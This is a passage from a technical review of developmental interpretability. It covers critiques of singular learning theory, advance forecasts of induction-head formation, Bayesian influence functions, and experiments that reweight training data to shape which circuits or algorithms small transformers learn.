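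Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* questions whether the free-energy formula applies to real networks. The formula holds as the number of examples goes to infinity while the number of parameters stays fixed. Real networks have so many parameters that they may never get close to this limit, and tiny imperfections can change what happens there. For example, a loss of w⁴ + 0.000001w² has an LLC of 1/2 because the second term dominates near zero. But this happens only when w is below 0.001 and the loss is around a trillionth. At any measurable scale, the loss behaves like w⁴, which gives an LLC of 1/4. Vaintrob still values LLC measurements, but as quantities from statistical physics that do not depend on SLT's account of them. On this view, a change in the estimated LLC can be a real sign of a new stage even if the free-energy formula does not explain it.

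In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A low LLC means that a solution is simple given how the model uses its parameters, which may not match what people would call simple. In Skalse's example, a model learns polynomials using one parameter for the x⁴ coefficient, a product of two for x³, and so on up to a product of five for the constant. Given the single data point (1, 1), the natural guess is f(x) = 1, but Skalse argued that f(x) = x⁴ has the lowest LLC because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

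That calculation does not quite work, because a squared product of parameters has an LLC of 1/2 at zero however many parameters it contains. With enough data to fix all five coefficients, every solution therefore has an LLC of 5/2, and x⁴ still has a lower free energy, but only because of a smaller term. The general point holds if the products are replaced with powers of single parameters (θ₁, θ₂², up to θ₅⁵), which gives an LLC of about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant.

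In the discussion that followed, Murfet thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. Others called the polynomial example artificial. Skalse agreed and expected a low LLC to go with simplicity in actual neural networks, but pointed out that this is an extra assumption. Both Murfet and Skalse thought SLT could help to explain phase transitions. The criticism therefore does little to weaken the case for using the LLC to detect stages, but it is a reason not to assume that a network whose LLC falls has found a rule that people would consider simpler.

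### Forecasts made in advance

All the findings so far in this section came from analyzing completed training runs. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all evidence for early warning is retrospective, and that no one has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

It is possible to estimate when induction heads will form without looking inside the network at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters:

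tokens before induction heads form = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of sequences in each training step and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Making B eight times larger roughly halves the number of steps needed but multiplies the number of tokens by 3.7. Model size made no significant difference. The predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986.

This correlation measures how well the formula fits the runs, not how well it predicts new ones. It also spans several orders of magnitude, so errors can still be sizeable. For Pythia models, which train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, but Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Aoyama and colleagues mark the start of the rise. Their formula also gives the same answer for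 every run with the same settings, so it cannot predict which of those runs will form induction heads earlier.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Howe (2026) tried to predict when a capability would emerge. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starting points. The ability to continue repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning signal was a previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit, which formed a median of 975 steps earlier. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

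Howe used 15 runs to set a forecast window from 825 to 1,125 steps after the signal, and the window was right for the other 15. A single fixed window covering every run would have been almost six times as wide. Howe posted the rule in a public code repository before training new networks to test it. The window was right for all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and for 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. There were no false alarms in six control runs where induction could not develop.

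Howe also looked for conditions that would break the rule, and found two:

- **A head that forms for another reason.** In a language where knowing the previous token was useful in itself, the signal gave a false alarm in all 10 runs in which induction could not develop. Requiring an early improvement in behaviour as well removed the false alarms, and this combined signal still came a median of 1,900 steps ahead.
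- **A different pace of training.** Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between signal and ability. Across 80 runs the signal came at about 84% of the time to emergence, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the signal's step. This was right in 5 out of 5 new runs, but it is a much looser forecast: a signal at step 5,000 gives a window of 1,250 steps instead of 300.

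These are real advance forecasts, an exception to the pattern Barez and colleagues describe. They cover one ability in very small networks, and they come from a single author who kept the pre-registration in a personal repository. They also depend on knowing the mechanism. In separate experiments on grokking, Howe tried a signal that didn't require this knowledge. It seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but it failed on new runs, where it raised false alarms and turned out to respond largely to the changes Howe had made to training.

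To forecast an ability in a large model with the successful method, developers would need a known precursor of that ability, several comparable runs to calibrate the forecast, and control runs in which the ability cannot form. Howe notes that most abilities of concern have no known precursor and that developers of the largest models typically have only one run to learn from.

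## Experiments that change the training data or the network

Howe's warning signal came before the ability to continue repeated sequences in almost every run, but a head that forms first does not necessarily cause what follows. Researchers test whether it does by changing the network or its training data.

### Making a circuit easier to form

Olsson and colleagues did this with a small change to the attention heads. A head computes a list of numbers called a key for every token, compares these keys with a query computed from the current token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match. In the sequence A B C A B, an induction head at the final B can find C only if the key at C records that B came before it. This normally requires a head in an earlier layer, which a one-layer model lacks.

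The "smeared key" mixes each token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. If s is 1, the head works as usual. If s is 0, the key at C is B's key, so a query that matches B makes the head attend to C, and the head can copy C. With this change, one-layer models gained the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and deeper models gained it earlier.

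Removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on the head at that checkpoint, as Barez and colleagues point out. The smeared key changed whether and when the circuit could form, and in-context learning changed with it. This is much better evidence that forming the circuit produces in-context learning.

The change is not perfectly targeted, because heads can use the previous token's key for purposes other than induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but accept that larger models may also use other mechanisms. They rate the experiment as medium-strength evidence about small models and weak evidence about large ones.

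Researchers can also suppress a mechanism during training. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues review, Chen and colleagues suppressed attention patterns that follow grammatical relations while training a model to fill in missing words. The grammatical ability that normally appears after these patterns was delayed.

### Estimating what each example contributes

In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences and found that in-context learning emerged only when items came in bursts and many classes were rare. When the same items were spread evenly, the networks stored the answers in their parameters instead.

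Experiments like this need new training runs for every property they test, and nobody can retrain a language model once for each document it has read. Training data attribution tries to estimate the result without retraining. Its classical tool, the influence function, estimates how the loss on a query example j would change if training example i counted slightly more:

influence of i on j = −∇ℓⱼ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*)

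Here θ* is the trained network's parameters, ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples, and H is the Hessian of the total training loss. Giving example i more weight pushes the parameters towards values that reduce its loss. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move, which is less in directions where the training loss curves steeply and more where it is nearly flat. The slope of ℓⱼ then converts this movement into a change in the loss on example j, the query.

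With a single parameter, slopes of 2 and 3 and a curvature of 10 give an influence of −(3 × 2)/10 = −0.6. Counting example i 1% more would lower the loss on j by about 0.006, so a negative influence means the example helps.

The formula assumes training has settled at a single stable minimum. A network partway through training has not reached one, and even a finished network usually has many equally good parameter settings nearby. The formula also assumes the Hessian is invertible, meaning the loss surface curves in every direction. In singular models like f(x) = abx, some directions have zero curvature, so the formula divides by zero. Researchers often add a constant to every curvature to avoid this, but the result then depends on the constant.

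Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single trained network with a posterior over the parameter settings around it. The influence becomes

influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

where the covariance measures how far the two losses rise and fall together across the posterior. Giving example i more weight shifts the posterior towards settings where its loss is low. If the loss on j also tends to be low there, example i helps with j. To estimate the covariance, the researchers use the same kind of noisy sampling around a checkpoint that others use for the LLC, so they need neither a minimum nor an invertible Hessian. Where the classical assumptions hold, the leading term of the new formula is the old one.

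In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the method linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". It also predicted the results of retraining experiments about as well as the best classical approximations. But accurate sampling is difficult in networks with many flat directions. The strength of the pull towards the checkpoint also helps define the posterior, and Kreer and colleagues have no rigorous way to choose this strength.

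### Why influence should change during training

An influence score for a finished network treats the effect of an example as fixed. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use singular learning theory to argue that it should change from stage to stage. Suppose the posterior is divided between an old phase and a new one, with probability p on the new phase. The covariance of two losses then has two parts. One is the average covariance within each phase. The other comes from the difference between the phases:

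between-phase covariance = p(1 − p) × (change in loss on i) × (change in loss on j)

If the average losses on two examples differ between the phases by 0.4 and 0.3, and both are lower in the new phase, the second part is largest halfway through the transition:

| Probability of the new phase | p(1 − p) | Between-phase covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.030 |
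| 90% | 0.09 | 0.011 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Peaks are largest for the examples on which the phases differ most, so a peak could show both that a transition is happening and what it affects. If the new phase is better on one example and worse on the other, the product is negative, and an example that used to help can become harmful.

However, the total need not peak. If the within-phase covariance is 0.20 in the old phase and 0.02 in the new one, the total falls throughout the transition. The argument also describes a Bayesian learner, so it needs testing on networks trained by gradient descent.

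### Testing the effect of timing

Lee and colleagues first trained a small linear network to list the features of eight living things. It learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it was learning the first distinction, the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow, since both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the same example hindered that learning. Influence peaked when the network started to make a new distinction.

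To check these estimates, they retrained the network without the dog, recorded the difference in loss throughout training, and found a similar pattern. The comparison somewhat favors the estimates, because they plotted the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining, but a separate mathematical derivation gave the same pattern.

They also removed the dog for just 100 passes through the data at a time. Removing it did the most harm to learning about the cat around pass 3,000, when the dog's estimated influence was most helpful, and helped the most around pass 6,000, when that influence was most harmful.

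In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, Lee and colleagues measured influence between tokens that complete a repeated pair, the kind that induction heads predict. This influence began to strengthen around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then weakened. They take this to match the development of the induction circuit that Tigges and colleagues described. But the start doesn't match well, because step 128 is only about 0.27 billion tokens into training, long before induction heads emerged in the larger models that Tigges and colleagues studied. The early signal may reflect something simpler than the circuit.

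A second run, with checkpoints every 100 steps, gave clearer results. The researchers measured influence on random sequences whose second half repeated the first, so only the repetition could help with prediction. Influence between the second halves of different sequences rose sharply as induction heads formed, while influence involving the first halves stayed low. However, the heads' induction scores started rising slightly earlier, so in this run the rise in influence marked the transition but gave no advance warning of it.

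The most direct test of timing used a 3-million-parameter transformer. In each run, the researchers quadrupled the weight of induction tokens in the loss for one 500-step window. They varied when the window started and kept the starting parameters and data order the same. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight during the first 500 steps, or from step 1,000 to 1,500, delayed the heads or stopped them from forming stably. A window starting at step 2,000 made little difference to when they formed. By steps 4,000 and 5,000, the circuit had begun to form and the measured influence was strengthening quickly. With windows starting at those steps, the heads developed rapidly, as early as step 5,000.

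Because only the timing differed, this is good evidence that the same data can have opposite effects at different stages of training. With one run per window, we can't tell how much the critical period varies between networks.

Lee and colleagues point out that methods that add up an example's influence over a whole run can miss effects that cancel out. One such method, TracIn, multiplies the gradient on a training example by the gradient on a query at each checkpoint and sums the results. If an example lowers a query's loss by 0.3 in one stage and raises it by 0.3 in another, the sum is zero. That may correctly describe the example's overall effect, but it hides its influence in each stage. Researchers can avoid this by looking at each checkpoint's contribution separately.

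### Choosing data to produce a mechanism

Influence functions connect training examples to losses. To connect them to parts of a network, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define a quantity called susceptibility. They measure some property φ of the network's internal structure, averaged over the posterior, and ask how fast it changes as they mix in a small share h of different data:

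susceptibility χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

The angle brackets denote the average, and nβ sets how strongly the data constrain the posterior. For an attention head, φ is the rise in loss when only that head's parameters vary, which is closely related to the head's LLC. As with Bayesian influence, the researchers can compute χ as a negative covariance, without retraining the network. The covariance is between φ and the difference in loss (the loss on the new data minus the usual loss).

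Baker and colleagues subtracted each head's average from its values. A negative value then suggests that the head helps to predict a token, and a positive value suggests that it works against the prediction. They used the pattern of these values to separate the induction heads from the other heads in a 3-million-parameter transformer.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation in reverse, starting from the structure they want and working out which data would produce it. If dh is a list of small changes to the weights of different data, and dμ is the resulting list of changes in structure, then

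dμ = χ dh, and so dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ is now a table of susceptibilities and χ⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest reweighting that should produce the desired change. Suppose one structural property has a susceptibility of 0.3 to one kind of text and 0.1 to another, and the aim is to raise it by 0.1. The solution is to increase the two weights by 0.3 and 0.1, since 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The equation is exact only for tiny changes, so larger ones need an experiment.

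Their first experiment targeted the induction circuit in the same type of 3-million-parameter model. They scored every training token by how strongly it was linked to the circuit, then multiplied the loss on the highest-scoring tokens by a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 throughout training. They did four runs for each weight. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and match repeated text more strongly. Models trained with a weight of 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

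This shows that the data caused the circuit to form, but it is a modest test of the equation, because the selected tokens were mostly repetitions and anyone who knew what induction heads do could have chosen similar ones by hand. The result also seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that extra weight at the start delays the circuit. This may be because Wang and Murfet kept the extra weight on through the later, receptive period, which could have offset any early harm, but neither team tested this explanation.

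### Choosing between two algorithms

Wang and Murfet's second experiment is more informative because the training task did not favour either outcome. Small transformers had to decide whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out sequences like "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a network could get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. Accuracy on the omitted sequences shows which rule a network follows, because it is near 1 if the network checks nesting and near 0 if it counts.

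When two solutions have the same loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other's. They measured susceptibilities in networks that had learned each rule and found two recognisable types of sequence. "Almost nested" sequences, like "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing brackets. "Almost equal" sequences, like "))()", have numbers of opening and closing brackets that differ by two, and tend to have too many closing brackets early on. Both rules reject all of these sequences, so adding more of them does not directly favour either rule.

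They then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Average accuracy on omitted sequences | Rule favoured, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 | Counting |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 | Nesting |

With more "almost nested" sequences in the training data, all 100 networks learned to count. Adding more "almost equal" sequences had a smaller effect in the other direction, and many networks still did not learn to check nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest this is because "almost equal" sequences were already more common in the original data.

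Both changes went in the predicted direction, but only one worked for the predicted reason. The "almost nested" data raised the LLC of the nesting solutions and barely affected the counting solutions, as intended. The "almost equal" data should have raised the LLC of the counting solutions, but it lowered the LLC of both types, especially the nesting solutions. Wang and Murfet think the change may have been too large for the linear equation to apply.

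The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the choice of data can determine which algorithm a network learns, but weaker evidence for the theory of how the data does this. The researchers identified the algorithms from the networks' answers and did not trace the circuits that carry them out.

### Larger models and whole training runs

Experiments on much larger models have mostly changed the data without tracking how mechanisms form. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using different filters to remove text related to dangerous biological knowledge. The filtered models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and later fine-tuning could not easily add it. The knowledge therefore depended on the removed text, but comparing finished models cannot show when it would have formed or which parts of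 the network would have carried it.

The methods that do follow mechanisms require a lot of computation. Wang and Murfet estimate that measuring susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. They expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster than the computation needed to measure a checkpoint, but they have not shown this for patterning. All the papers on Bayesian influence and susceptibility discussed here have authors at Timaeus, so other groups need to test the methods.

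Changing one part of the data can also affect mechanisms that researchers meant to leave alone. When Wang and Murfet suppressed the induction tokens, the heads' responses to numbers and parts of words also changed. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data can make a model memorise more of other people's.

Most of these interventions were also fixed before training began. Wang and Murfet calculated their weights from networks that had already finished training, so they had to complete one training run before they could intervene in another. Lee and colleagues changed the weights partway through training, but on a schedule set in advance. Wang and Murfet hope eventually to adjust the data as structures emerge.

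Barez and colleagues describe how researchers could monitor and correct a network during training by setting an acceptable range for a measurement beforehand, tracking it at each checkpoint, intervening if it leaves that range, and checking that the unwanted ability does not return. They found no published system that does all of this at scale. The closest work concerns fine-tuning, where researchers have tracked traits such as sycophancy as directions in a model's internal activity and steered the model during training to limit them.
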